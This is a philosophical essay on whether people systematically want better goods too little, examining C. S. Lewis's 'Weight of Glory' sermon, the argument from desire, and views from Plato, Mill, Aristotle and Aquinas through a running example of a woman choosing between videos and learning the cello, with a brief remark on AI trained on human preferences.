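# Do people want too little? The psychology of settling for lesser goods, and what it means for AI built to serve human preferences

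## What it would mean to want too little

The undervaluation claim is that people, on average, want better goods less than those goods would be worth to them. A good here is anything that can make a life go better, such as a friendship, a skill or a quiet evening. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made a well-known version of the claim in a sermon, where he said that human desires are too weak rather than too strong. Whether he was right depends partly on what makes something good for a person, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how people choose and how their choices turn out, which psychologists and economists study. The question now has practical importance because developers train AI systems on people's choices and ratings, which may be a poor guide to what is good for people if they want better goods too little.

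Suppose Ana spends her evenings watching short videos. She says she would like to play the cello, but she does not practise. This is not enough to tell us whether she wants too little. Perhaps she comes home exhausted and watching videos is the best thing she could do with the evening. Perhaps she likes the thought of being a cellist but would hate practising scales. Ana wants too little only if her desire to play the cello is weaker than its value to her warrants.

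### Worth and wanting

Let V(g) be what a good g is worth to a person who has it, and D(g) how strongly she wants it. Having a good must include being able to use or appreciate it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014), a survey of one family of views about wellbeing, quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says of acquired tastes that giving him caviar now would do him no favour unless it were part of training his palate. Similarly, giving Ana a cello tonight would do her no favour unless it were part of learning to play. V(cello) therefore has to mean what being able to play would be worth to the person she would be by then, minus the burden of the years of learning.

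Worth and wanting have no common unit, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other. Ratios are safer. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, defends an ideal on which a person's attitudes are proportional to the value of their objects: if one pleasure is ten times greater than another, she should ideally desire it ten times as much. Hurka's subject is virtue, including concern for other people, but the same shape fits a single person's own goods. Where a is better for someone than b, the undervaluation claim is that, on average,

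D(a)/D(b) < V(a)/V(b).

Put this way, "Ana wants the cello too little" and "Ana wants the videos too much" describe the same fact, since either would produce the same ratio. Telling them apart requires comparing both with other goods, such as sleep. If Ana would give up about as much sleep for the videos as they are worth, but far less for the cello than it is worth, then she wants the cello too little. If she wanted everything half as strongly, no ratio would change. So anyone who says that human desire is too weak across the board needs to say what it is too weak compared with.

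D(g) is ambiguous too. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman argues that desires are strong or weak along several dimensions, none of which is inherently the real one: how intensely a person feels the desire, how highly she values its object, how much it moves her to act, how long it lasts and how often it comes back. A desire can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. Smokers report stronger cravings when experimenters lead them to expect a cigarette soon, and Burdman thinks it more plausible that the prospect has intensified the feeling than that it has strengthened the desire. Ana's phone is always within reach, so her desire to watch videos may feel strong for a similar reason. Her wish to play the cello might have lasted ten years and come back every time she heard one, even if she still chose the videos every evening. That wish would be weak by how much it moves her to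 act, but not by how long it has lasted or how often it comes back.

Nor does everyone accept that wanting ought to follow worth. Pettigrove (2022), in *What Virtue Adds to Value*, points out that admirable parents do not love a ten-year-old more than a four-year-old because the elder has more good qualities, and that people settle on their projects through some mixture of ability, opportunity and what happens to interest them. His example is Joan, who gives her working life to medieval Welsh literature though there were arguably worthier things she could have done, and who seems none the worse for it. This is a good objection to blaming Ana. It is less damaging to the undervaluation claim, which needs no blame: it says only that people would do better with goods they now want too weakly. (It also helps that V(g) is worth *to her*. Joan's fascination with the Welsh texts is presumably part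 of what makes them worth so much to Joan.)

### Three faults

A person's wants can fall short of what things are worth to them in at least three ways, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose playing the cello would be worth 10 to Ana, and her evening habit of watching videos is worth 2.

She might rank them in the wrong order, with a desire of 1 for the cello and 2 for the videos. If she had to choose between them, she would choose the videos, even though the cello is better.

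Or she might rank them correctly but want the cello too weakly, at 3 against 2 instead of 10 against 2. This does no harm if she is sure to get whichever she chooses, but success at the cello is uncertain. Suppose Ana has a one-in-three chance of sticking with it long enough to play well. The gamble is worth about 3.3, more than the videos, but her desire for it, discounted in the same way, is only 1. So she watches the videos, although she would truthfully say that she prefers the cello. A smaller distortion would mislead her only in close calls. Hurka has a parallel case about selfishness. Someone who cares 30 percent more about her own good than about other people's will wrongly take nine units for herself over ten for someone else, but she chooses rightly whenever her own share is seven or less. Similarly, if Ana wanted the cello four times as much as the videos when it was worth five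 times as much, she would seldom go wrong. The undervaluation claim is therefore interesting only if the shortfall is large or close calls are common.

The better good might also never enter the comparison. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood may stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. It would be odd to say that he wants to be a gardener too weakly, because he has heard the word but has no idea of the work to weigh against staying. Ana is not in his position, since she brings up the cello herself. But there may be other goods she has never thought of, such as joining a choir, and at nine in the evening the cello may not cross her mind.

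### What "systematic" adds

The undervaluation claim is that people's errors about the better goods lean towards wanting them too little. Showing that people often misjudge what things are worth is not enough to support it, because errors can run either way. Ana wants the cello too little, while her neighbour wanted a piano far too much and bought one that now goes unplayed. If errors in each direction were equally likely, they would cancel out across enough people and goods.

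Interviews about the options people passed over would turn up many undervalued goods even if everyone's wants were unbiased but noisy estimates of worth. People choose what they want most, so they would tend to choose goods they had overrated and pass over goods they had underrated. A fair test of whether people want too little therefore has to sort goods by how good they are, not by whether people chose them, and this requires some estimate of V that doesn't depend on what people want.

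### What makes a good worth having

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three kinds, and the undervaluation claim means something different on each.

On the pleasure theory, or hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. V(cello) is then the enjoyment Ana would get from playing over the years, minus the tedium of learning. The undervaluation claim becomes the claim that the better goods would please people more than the strength of their wanting suggests. In principle, one could test this by getting many people like Ana to play and asking them how it feels. Such gaps do occur. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, describes depressed people who expect little or no enjoyment from an activity and then enjoy it when they get it, but a symptom of an illness doesn't show that people in general want too little. Hedonism also faces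 a well-known objection. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked without their knowing it was an illusion. If only pleasure counts, a flawless illusion of playing the cello is worth as much to Ana as playing it. Those who think she would be missing something think that V includes more than pleasure, and a survey of enjoyment would not measure the rest.

On the desire theory, what is good for people is getting what they want. Heathwood notes that most or all desire theorists accept that the stronger a desire is, the more its satisfaction benefits the person. In the simplest version of the theory, then, V(g) rises and falls with D(g). The better good is the one Ana wants more, so the undervaluation claim, that she wants the better good too little, is nearly a contradiction.

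Even the simple theory leaves a little room for wanting too little, because getting what Ana wants tonight can frustrate other desires she has now or will have later. Desire theorists also have independent reasons to complicate the theory. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves her with an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, which she can always satisfy. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the injection has improved her life enormously, and hardly anyone can believe that. So D can be very high while V is about zero. Parfit also argues that we should count the desires a person *would* have had in the other lives open to her. If Ana would be mildly glad to have kept her evenings of videos, and very glad to have learned the cello, then the cello was better for her, however weakly she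 wants it today. With that amendment, the undervaluation claim makes sense again. It says that people's current wants give too little weight to the lives they would have been gladder to lead.

The unamended theory also has trouble with people who want very little. Tully cites Viktor Frankl's account of concentration camp prisoners who became so apathetic that they lay on their bunks and responded to nothing, not even threats. They had no desires left to frustrate, so the theory cannot say that they were badly off. Spaid (2020) argues in *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* that the theory even seems to count people as doing rather well if they want almost nothing and get nearly all of it. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, replies that the difficulty arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all, which would make it much rarer. Even so,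 it is awkward for a theory of wellbeing to imply that one way to do well is to stop wanting things.

On the objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and the cello plausibly offers all three. V no longer depends on D, so the undervaluation claim is coherent and could be true of everyone at once. The difficulty is now to justify what goes on the list, such as why the cello belongs there and short videos do not. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that a thing can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. That seems sensible, but it makes value depend partly on desire or enjoyment again, so the cello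 would be worth nothing to Ana if she would never come to care for it.

### What Ana chooses, what she says, and what she would want

Researchers can't observe V directly under any of these theories, so they work with preferences. A *revealed preference* is what we infer from a person's choices, assuming she chooses what she prefers. Ana spends her evenings watching videos, so her revealed preference is for videos. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked, which for Ana is the cello. Her *true preference* is what she would want if her information and reasoning were free of errors, though philosophers still dispute the exact definition. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick described something similar when he imagined a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining a thing would be like.

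Economists came to rely on choices for practical reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure, whereas economists can observe choices, rank them and put a monetary value on them. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou still held early in the twentieth century that wellbeing lay in states of consciousness, and he used desires only to measure it. Later economists treated the satisfaction of preferences as wellbeing itself. One of them, John Harsanyi, defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants the ultimate test of what is good for them.

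The gap between what Ana says and what she does doesn't by itself show that she undervalues the cello. She may say she prefers it only because it sounds better than videos when somebody asks. Or she may be reporting a judgment that the cello is good, not a desire to play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire describes a view on which these are different states, either of which can lead to action. Matching stated and revealed preferences don't rule out undervaluation either. The monk says he wants to stay and does stay, but he may still be missing the life that would have suited him best.

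### Five candidate causes

Suppose that Ana does want the cello too little. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true of her. She may not know what playing music is like because she has never done it, though ignorance alone could mislead her in either direction, as it did the neighbour with the piano. She may have a low opinion of herself and think the cello is for other people. If lessons were always out of reach, she may have let the wish fade until it stopped hurting. Or she may forecast badly, expecting practice to feel worse than it would or playing to give her less.

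Or she may fail to pursue what she knows is better. In that case she judges the cello correctly and in some sense wants it, but picks up the phone anyway. Telling her more about the cello probably wouldn't change how she spends her evenings.

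## Lewis's argument that our desires are too weak

Lewis preached his sermon "The Weight of Glory" at the university church in Oxford on 8 June 1941 and reprinted it in *The Weight of Glory and Other Addresses* (1949). The passage people usually quote, about a child making mud pies, is on its second page. Lewis gives several reasons for thinking that people want too little, and some could be right even if others are wrong. Some could persuade only a Christian, while others apply just as well to Ana and her cello.

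### Unselfishness, love and mud pies

Lewis begins by saying that if you asked twenty good men to name the highest virtue, nineteen would say unselfishness, whereas the great Christians of the past would have said love. He thinks the change matters because love aims at securing good things for other people, while unselfishness suggests going without them oneself, as if that were the point. He grants that the New Testament has plenty about self-denial, but never as an end in itself. People are to take up their crosses in order to follow Christ, and nearly every description of what they will find if they do appeals to desire.

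Lewis blames Kant and the Stoics for the idea that it is bad to want one's own good and hope to enjoy it. He says this in passing, without citing a text, and it is somewhat unfair to Kant, who thought that acting from a desire for happiness earns no moral credit but did not think the desire itself was bad. Lewis's argument doesn't depend much on this history, though. It only requires that wanting good things for oneself is not a vice, since otherwise there would be no reason to regret weak desires.

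Lewis's main claim is that, given the size of the rewards the Gospels promise, Christ seems to find our desires too weak. He says people amuse themselves with drink, sex and ambition even though "infinite joy is offered us". He compares them to a child in a slum who turns down a holiday at the sea to go on making mud pies, because he can't picture what he is being offered.

The child chooses mud pies because he has no idea what the holiday would be like, not because he compared the two and wanted the holiday too little. He never considers the holiday, much as the young monk never considered gardening. The story is persuasive because the adults who hear it have been to the sea and know that he is missing something. But nobody in the church that day had been to heaven, so being sure about the child gave Lewis's listeners no reason to be equally sure that they were missing something themselves.

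Lewis's argument also depends on the word "infinite." If a is infinite joy and b is a drink, then V(a)/V(b), the ratio of what they are worth, is infinite, and any finite ratio of desires falls short of it. Someone who wanted infinite joy a million times more than a drink would still want it too little. This makes Lewis's claim true of everyone, even of saints, but only because the joy on offer is infinite. To tell whether people want a finite good such as playing the cello too little, we have to find out how strongly they want it and what it would be worth to them.

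### The schoolboy learning Greek

Lewis argues that wanting a reward is mercenary only when the reward has no natural connection with what earns it. This is his reply to the objection that a religion which promises rewards makes its followers mercenary. A man who marries a woman for her money is mercenary because money has no natural connection with love, but a man who wants to marry the woman he loves is not, because marriage does. Likewise, a general who fights well to get a peerage is mercenary, but one who fights well to win is not. Lewis says that proper rewards like these are "the activity itself in consummation", not prizes added afterwards.

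In Lewis's example of learning Greek, enjoying the poetry is a proper reward for learning the language, but a boy starting on the grammar cannot look forward to Sophocles as a lover looks forward to marriage. He works to get good marks, stay out of trouble or please his parents. At best he hopes for some later good that he cannot yet picture or want. His motives alone might make him seem mercenary. But he comes to enjoy the poetry gradually, with no clear starting point, and the closer he gets to the reward, the more he is able to want it for its own sake. Lewis thinks Christians are in much the same position. They begin by obeying, and the first reward of obedience is a growing power to desire heaven.

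I think this is the most useful part of the sermon for someone who doesn't share Lewis's religion. (The philosopher Agnes Callard later used the word *aspiration* for the effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully have.) If desire for a good comes only with practice, the strength of a beginner's desire is poor evidence of what the good would be worth to her later. Ana's wish to play the cello is half-hearted, but a future cellist might start out that way, and so might someone who will never care for the instrument.

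The boy can't choose Greek for what is good about it, so somebody else has to choose it for him. Lewis later wrote about how schools shape their pupils' feelings in *The Abolition of Man*. The boy's growing desire for Greek isn't enough to show the adult that it is worth the trouble, because Parfit's drug also creates a strong desire without doing anyone any good. Lewis could answer that the boy comes to enjoy Greek, whereas the drug gives no pleasure. But people also come to enjoy poker and cigarettes that they didn't enjoy at first.

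According to Lewis, only people who already enjoy Greek poetry know firsthand that it is the proper reward for learning Greek. They are a selected group, because most of the boys who hated Greek presumably gave it up. Perhaps those boys stopped too soon, or perhaps they would have hated Sophocles too.

### A desire with the wrong object

Lewis makes a second, less discussed point about the schoolboy. An imaginative boy may neglect his Greek to read Shelley and Swinburne in secret. He already has the desire that Greek would satisfy, but he has attached it to English poetry, which seems to him unrelated to Greek and competes with it for his time. Lewis says that if God made human beings for heaven, the desire for heaven will likewise already be in us, but attached to other things, and may even look like heaven's rival.

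On Lewis's account, people desire heaven only weakly because their longing goes to other things. Someone might ache for a childhood summer, or for whatever she hears in a piece of music.

Ana could be in this position even if we set theology aside. If half the videos she watches were of street musicians, her love of music would help keep her from learning to play. If she then took up the cello and lost interest in those videos but not in the others, that would suggest that the videos had been satisfying the same desire as the cello.

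Lewis says the comparison breaks down at one point. Milton may be just as good as Aeschylus, so a boy who stays with English poetry has not fixed on a false object. But heaven is different, he thinks. If our real destiny is a good beyond time and beyond anything finite, then any other good we fix on must be "in some degree fallacious", and at best a symbol of what would satisfy us. He applies this to beauty, saying we will be disappointed if we trust the books and music in which we thought it was located, because it only came through them, and what came through was longing. Wordsworth identified beauty with certain moments in his own past, but Lewis says that if he had gone back to them, he would have found only a reminder of it there too.

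Lewis concedes a lot with his remark about Milton. The schoolboy is his best example from ordinary life of a person who cannot yet want what he is working for, but on Lewis's own account the boy might do about as well if he never got there. The example shows that people can fail to want something they would come to love. To show that they settle for less, Lewis also needs to claim that this thing is better than what they have.

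In the second half of the sermon, Lewis describes finding out what he himself wanted. The Bible's promise of "glory" did not appeal to him. It suggested either fame, which he saw as a competitive passion, or luminosity, and he asked who would wish to become "a kind of living electric light bulb". Then he found that Milton, Samuel Johnson and Thomas Aquinas had all taken heavenly glory to mean fame with God, or God's approval. This sent him back to his own longing. He noticed that when the music ended or the light went from a landscape, part of the pain was that the beauty had taken no notice of him, and he had wanted to be acknowledged. He says he began to learn what he really wanted "by ceasing for a moment to consider my own wants".

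If Lewis was right about himself, asking people to look harder at their desires will not always reveal what they want. He learned more from a description that at first did not appeal to him. But he might instead have acquired the wish for God's approval from his reading, or redescribed a vague longing to fit a doctrine he already accepted, and either could have felt like a discovery. Preaching at Duke Divinity School, MacSwain (2013) praised Lewis for seeing people as "essentially incomplete desirers" who are confused about their true good and need help to find it. He also pointed out that Lewis seems to realise partway through that what he is doing to his listeners may be problematic. Lewis says that he is almost "committing an indecency", and that perhaps he is trying to weave a spell. If a good preacher can create a longing as well as uncover one, the fact that his listeners recognise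 it is weak evidence that they had it before he started.

### From hunger to food

Lewis argues that something probably exists that would satisfy this longing. He accepts the objection that being hungry does not prove that we have bread, since a man may starve on a raft in the Atlantic. But the man's hunger does show that he belongs to a species that eats and lives in a world where there are things to eat. Lewis concludes that his desire for paradise, though it does not prove that he will enjoy it, is "a pretty good indication that such a thing exists". He is equally careful in *Mere Christianity*, where he says that if nothing in this world can satisfy one of his desires, "the most probable explanation" is that he was made for another world (reproduced in *The Apologetics of Joy*, 2013). Elsewhere he writes that the object of the longing must exist "if nature makes nothing in vain", and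 Smilde (2014), in *Horrid Red Herrings*, complains that most commentators have ignored the "if".

The philosopher John Beversluis named this the "argument from desire" in a critical book about Lewis in 1985. His version, which *The Apologetics of Joy* also gives, is stricter than anything in the sermon. It uses Lewis's term "Joy" for an unsatisfied longing that is itself more desirable than any satisfaction. It runs roughly as follows:

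1. For every natural desire, there is something that would satisfy it.
2. Joy is a natural desire that nothing in the natural world can satisfy.
3. Therefore something beyond the natural world exists, and Joy is a desire for it.

Beversluis thought that this begged the question, because Lewis could not know that *every* natural desire has an object before he knew whether Joy has one. Probe's *C.S. Lewis and the Riddle of Joy* quotes Beversluis's comparison with a teacher who says that every student in the class has failed the test. She can say so only if she already knows that each of them has failed.

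Holyer (1988), in *The Argument from Desire*, accepts that the deduction fails and offers an inductive argument instead. Food satisfies hunger, and most other types of natural desire also have some type of thing that satisfies them, so Joy probably does too. A starving man is not a counterexample, because food exists even if he has none. Holyer admits that the desires for immortality and perfection might be real exceptions, and he concludes only that the argument has "indeterminate force".

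Even this may be generous to the argument. Hunger matches food because animals with no appetite for food starved and left no descendants. Nothing similar would have given people a desire for heaven, so the match between hunger and food gives little reason to expect that the desire for heaven has a real object.

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg goes further and suggests why people might have a longing that nothing satisfies. According to Nielsen and Vestergaard's *On the apologetic relevance of C.S. Lewis’s theology of unfulfilled desires* (2026), he proposes that restless people may have outcompeted complacent ones for territory, resources and partners. Solas' *A Beginner’s Guide to the Theistic Argument from Desire* replies that chronically restless people might just as well have lost out to everyone else. Both are guesses about what would have helped early humans. Another critic, Gregory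 Bassham, grants that Joy may be some evidence for God but says it is "not anything to write home about". Nielsen and Vestergaard also give the argument low evidential value, although they write as Christian apologists.

We can also put numbers on it. *A Bayesian Exploration of C.S. Lewis’s ‘Argument from Desire’* (2022) starts with theism and naturalism at even odds, and estimates that longings like these are 80 percent likely if theism is true and 50 percent likely if naturalism is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of theism given the longings is then

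(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.615.

So someone who thought theism 50 percent likely should now think it about 62 percent likely, and someone who started at 10 percent should now be at about 15. The 80 and the 50 are judgment calls, and a reader who thinks the longings are equally likely whether or not theism is true should not change their view.

The French atheist André Comte-Sponville draws the opposite conclusion from the same desire. He says he would prefer that God existed, and that this is one reason he doesn't believe it, since people may have invented what they most wanted. Williams, in *C.S. Lewis as a Central Figure in Formulating the Theistic Argument*, replies that we also strongly desire many things that we know exist. That seems right, but it means that strongly desiring something is poor evidence either for or against its existence.

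Lewis may not have been trying to prove anything to sceptics. Smilde argues that he was preaching to people who already believed in God, and reasoning from God's existence to an afterlife. Nielsen and Vestergaard think Lewis had an argument against materialism, but cared more about getting people to notice the longing and see it in a Christian light. On either view, the sermon gives a listener who doubts there is a heaven little help in deciding whether she wants too little.

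### Taking out the theology

The claim that every other good is in some degree fallacious depends on the premise that infinite joy is offered to us. Without that premise, the beauty could be in the music itself. Our wanting more after we hear it doesn't prove that it isn't. In an example from Beversluis that Holyer quotes, Sam is hungry again four hours after breakfast, but that doesn't prove he wanted something other than food.

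Holyer replies that Lewis meant something narrower: music satisfies the desire for music but not a separate desire, Joy. Holyer asks whether Joy might be the desire for a completely satisfying life, made up of many finite goods. He thinks Lewis would tell us to attend carefully to the experience, which would convince us that it is something else. He adds that one could try to argue that such a life would require a God. But a person who attends to the experience and finds otherwise has no reason to accept the first answer, and Holyer does not develop the second. He therefore hasn't ruled out that the pang Ana feels when she hears a cello is a wish for a fuller life than the one she has.

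Even without the theology, Lewis's argument gives three reasons people may want too little. They may be unable to imagine a better good, they may come to want it only through practice, or they may have fixed their desire for it on something else. But limited experience can also make people want something too much. A child who cannot imagine the sea also cannot imagine how a holiday there might disappoint, such as a week of rain in a boarding house. Nielsen, writing with Vestergaard, describes dreaming about sailing for a long time before he first set foot on a yacht. He loved it immediately, but it was not what he had expected, and part of the longing remained.

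Lewis thought such disappointment was normal. In *Mere Christianity*, as Nielsen and Vestergaard explain, he says that the longings people bring to marriage, travel and learning include something that "just faded away in the reality". He believed that people expect too much from earthly goods and want heaven too little. Without heaven, his claim in these passages is that people *overrate* ordinary goods, including some of the best ones. A secular admirer of the mud pies would have to show nearly the opposite, that people underrate the better ordinary goods relative to the lesser ones, so that learning to play disappoints Ana less than another evening of videos does. Lewis gives no evidence about that.

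### Could a contented person count against him?

Some people say their careers, spouses and children have satisfied them. Loftus lists this among Beversluis's objections to Lewis in *C.S. Lewis and the Search for Rational Religion by John Beversluis*, a sympathetic review of the book's revised edition. Lewis's answer is that such people are far too easily pleased.

In *Mere Christianity*, Lewis makes his view even harder to refute. Nielsen and Vestergaard explain that he describes two mistaken ways of dealing with unfulfilled longing. The "fool" blames the things he has tried and moves on to another woman, hobby or trip. The "disillusioned sensible man" decides that what he longed for was an illusion and represses the part of himself that longed for it. Lewis can then say that a restless person shows that earthly goods don't satisfy her, and that a settled person may have repressed her longing.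 If he can count both in his favour, neither gives us much reason to believe him.

Lewis did think there was a test. A man who diligently followed the desire, pursuing each false object until he saw it was false and then giving it up, would learn that nothing in this life could satisfy it. Holyer admits that the result could go the other way, in which case the argument from desire might become an argument *against* God's existence. The word "diligently" is a problem, though, because anyone who reports that marriage or music did satisfy him can be told that he didn't follow the desire far enough, just as a defender of Greek can tell the boy who gave up that he should have kept going.

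The argument is easier to test with ordinary goods, because people can try them. Suppose we found a few hundred people who were content to spend their evenings watching videos, and offered a random half of them two years of free cello lessons. We would fix the length in advance, so that nobody could later claim it was too short, and count everyone who was offered lessons, including those who quit. If they had been content only because they didn't know what they were missing, most should be glad they had the lessons and want to continue. If most were relieved to stop, they were probably right to be content without the cello.

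A third group would need to spend the same two years getting good at something that hardly anyone considers better than the videos, such as a phone game. If this group became as devoted to the game as the cellists were to the cello, the cellists' devotion would be poor evidence that they had been missing something better.

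## Earlier explanations of why people settle for less

More than two thousand years before Lewis, philosophers were explaining why people settle for less. Some thought people don't know of anything better. Others thought people have too low an opinion of themselves, or that they shrink from what a great good would demand of them. What would get Ana to take up the cello depends on which of these is stopping her.

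### Mistaking the middle for the top

The oldest of these explanations is in Book IX of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*). Socrates, the main speaker, imagines a man who rises from the bottom of the world to the middle. Looking back, the man thinks he has reached the top, because he has never seen what is above him. Plato thinks people make the same mistake about pleasure. Between pain and pleasure there is a neutral state, and people who have just stopped hurting mistake it for pleasure. The sick say that nothing is sweeter than health, though they didn't notice this before they fell ill. He thinks most bodily pleasures, including the most intense ones, are relief of this kind. Pleasant smells are an exception, because no pain comes before or after them.

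This man's mistake runs in a predictable direction, which isn't true of ignorance in general. He assumes the highest place he has been is the top, so he overrates it whenever there is something higher. Lewis's child with the mud pies makes the same mistake. Ana differs because she has heard cellists play and suspects that something is better than her evenings of videos. She has to guess how good it is, and she could guess too high.

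Many philosophers deny that anyone can make the mistake Plato describes. If Ana believes she is feeling pleasure, they say, then she is. Erginel, who defends Plato, acknowledges that this is the more popular view. But the undervaluation claim can do without Plato's stronger thesis. Even if relief is a real pleasure, Ana may still be wrong to think that it is about as good as an evening gets. (Epicurus would have said that she was right, since he held that freedom from pain is the height of pleasure.)

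If Plato's account fits Ana, she should enjoy the videos most after her worst days at work, and much less on a Sunday when she has slept well. If she enjoys them just as much when rested, they give her more than relief, and we need another explanation of why she settles for them.

Plato also argues that the pleasures of learning are more real than those of eating. He describes hunger as an emptiness of the body and ignorance as an emptiness of the soul, and he thinks knowledge fills the soul more truly than food fills the body, because knowledge concerns things that never change. A reader who doubts that unchanging things are more real has no reason to accept this. He then calculates how much more pleasant the best life is than the worst. The tyrant stands three steps from the oligarch, who stands three steps from the philosopher-king. Three times three is nine, and nine cubed is 729, so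 the king's life is 729 times as pleasant. This is a ratio of V, the worth of one life against another, which is the kind of comparison the undervaluation claim requires. But it rests on wordplay about steps, and Shorey warns in his notes against taking it too seriously.

### The people who have tried both

Socrates points out that the lover of money, the lover of honour and the lover of wisdom will each praise his own life. To decide whose pleasures are better, he proposes to judge by experience, intelligence and discussion, and says the lover of wisdom has the advantage in all three. The lover of wisdom has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and honour comes to anyone who succeeds at what he sets out to do. But the lover of money may never have experienced the pleasure of learning, and would find it hard to even if he tried.

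John Stuart Mill turned this idea into a general test in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). The test compares two pleasures by relying on the judgment of people who know both and are equally capable of enjoying both.

1. If all or almost all of J decidedly prefer a, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, then a is the more desirable pleasure.
2. If they prefer a even though they know that more discontent comes with it, and would not give it up for any amount of b that they could enjoy, then a is also higher in *quality*.
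3. If the members of J disagree, the majority decides.

Mill thought that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings would pass the second, more demanding part of the test when compared with those of mere sensation. A cellist can watch videos on a Tuesday and still pass, but she fails if she would give up playing for good in return for enough videos. Ana's case requires only the first part. If nearly everyone who knows both prefers playing the cello, then playing is better, whatever Ana wants tonight. Mill therefore offers an estimate of V that doesn't depend on the desires we are checking, which a fair test of the undervaluation claim was missing. Philosophers build on his idea when they define a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want.

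The first part of the test only ranks the two pleasures, so it could show that Ana ranks them wrongly, but not that she ranks them correctly and still wants the cello too weakly. To find that out, we would have to ask the judges how many evenings of videos they would want in exchange for giving up one evening of playing. If they typically said five and Ana said one and a half, by their standard she would want the cello too weakly. Mill could accept this extension, since he also says that only experienced people can compare amounts of pleasure.

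Training may bias the judges. Cellists are a selected group, like the boys who stuck with Greek, and years of practice may have changed their tastes as well as informed them. Some may have lost any taste for short videos, in which case Mill's own condition disqualifies them, because they are no longer equally capable of enjoying both. Socrates has never been a contented fool, so he has tried the fool's pleasures only as Socrates, much as a cellist might watch videos while worrying about tomorrow's rehearsal. This casts doubt on Mill's claim that if a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates, it is because they know only their own side of the question, whereas he knows both.

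The judges may also disagree. Mill lets the majority decide, but with three or more goods, majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose one judge ranks the cello first, chess second and gardening third, another ranks chess first, gardening second and the cello third, and the last ranks gardening first, the cello second and chess third. Then two of the three prefer the cello to chess, two prefer chess to gardening, and two prefer gardening to the cello. Even a clear majority is only some evidence about people on average, which is what the undervaluation claim concerns, and it may be a poor guide for one person. If seven judges in ten prefer playing, Ana may still resemble the other three.

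Finally, some people who know both pleasures choose the lower one. Mill replies that some of them act from weakness, taking the nearer good although they know it is worth less, as when someone ruins his health by overindulgence. Others were enthusiastic for noble things when they were young and later sank into indolence. Mill says these people did not choose the lower pleasures over the higher, because they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. He doubts that anyone who remained equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

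Both replies describe things that happen, but together they make the test very hard to fail. If a lapsed cellist says she prefers videos, Mill can say that she is weak or that she has lost the capacity, and either way her preference doesn't count. A fair test would have to establish who is capable *before* asking what they prefer. We could ask lapsed players to play for an evening, count as capable those who enjoyed it about as much as they used to, and then ask them on a quiet day which pleasure they would rather keep. If many chose the videos, Mill would be wrong about the cello.

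Mill's reply about the tender plant is also awkward for the undervaluation claim. If Ana had played as a girl and lost the capacity for good, playing would no longer be worth much to her, and she would be right not to want it. Her loss would be sad, but she wouldn't be undervaluing anything still open to her. His explanation supports the claim only if the person can regain the capacity or, like Ana as described so far, never developed it but still could. Ana should then come to prefer the cello once she can play it. If she learned to play, enjoyed it, and still calmly preferred her old evenings, something other than ignorance had kept her from the cello.

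### Thinking oneself unworthy

A person may know how good something is but think it is meant for other people. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares what people deserve with what they claim. The great-souled man deserves great things and claims them. The vain man claims great things he doesn't deserve. The small-souled man, whom W. D. Ross's translation calls "unduly humble", claims less than he deserves, whether he deserves a lot or a little. Someone who deserves little and claims little is not small-souled, so on Aristotle's view a modest life is not a sign of a fault.

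Aristotle says that the small-souled man robs himself of what he deserves. He holds back even from noble undertakings because he thinks he is unworthy of them. He seems not to know himself, since otherwise he would have desired the things he was worthy of. Aristotle considers this fault both worse and more common than vanity. His view is close to the undervaluation claim, because it implies that people underestimate themselves more often than they overestimate themselves. But he gives no reason for thinking the fault is more common, so someone who has met more vain people than humble ones could disagree.

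Aristotle is mainly thinking of honour, which people can deserve or fail to deserve, but nobody needs to deserve a cello. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas has a version that fits Ana better. In *The Summa Theologica* he defines *pusillanimity*, from the Latin for smallness of soul, as refusing to attempt what is within one's power. His example is the servant in the parable who buried his master's money out of fear instead of trading with it. According to Aquinas, the pusillanimous person doesn't know what he is capable of and fears failing at something he wrongly thinks is beyond him. Aquinas thinks discouragement can cause the fault too, and he reads Saint Paul's warning to fathers not to provoke their children as a warning about this.

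In the earlier example, a one-in-three chance of playing well made the cello worth trying. Now suppose Ana wants the cello at its full worth of 10 but thinks her chance is only one in ten. Trying then seems worth 1, less than the 2 her videos are worth, so she watches the videos. Her only mistake is about her chance of success. This kind of pusillanimity makes people settle for less, but it doesn't fit the undervaluation claim, which says that people *want* the better good too little. Aristotle's small-souled man does fit the claim, because his low opinion of himself keeps him from desiring the good.

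We could tell the two apart if a teacher could guarantee Ana that she would play well after the usual years of practice. If she then signed up at once, she had already wanted the cello enough and had only doubted herself. If she still hesitated, either she didn't want the cello enough or she found the practice too burdensome.

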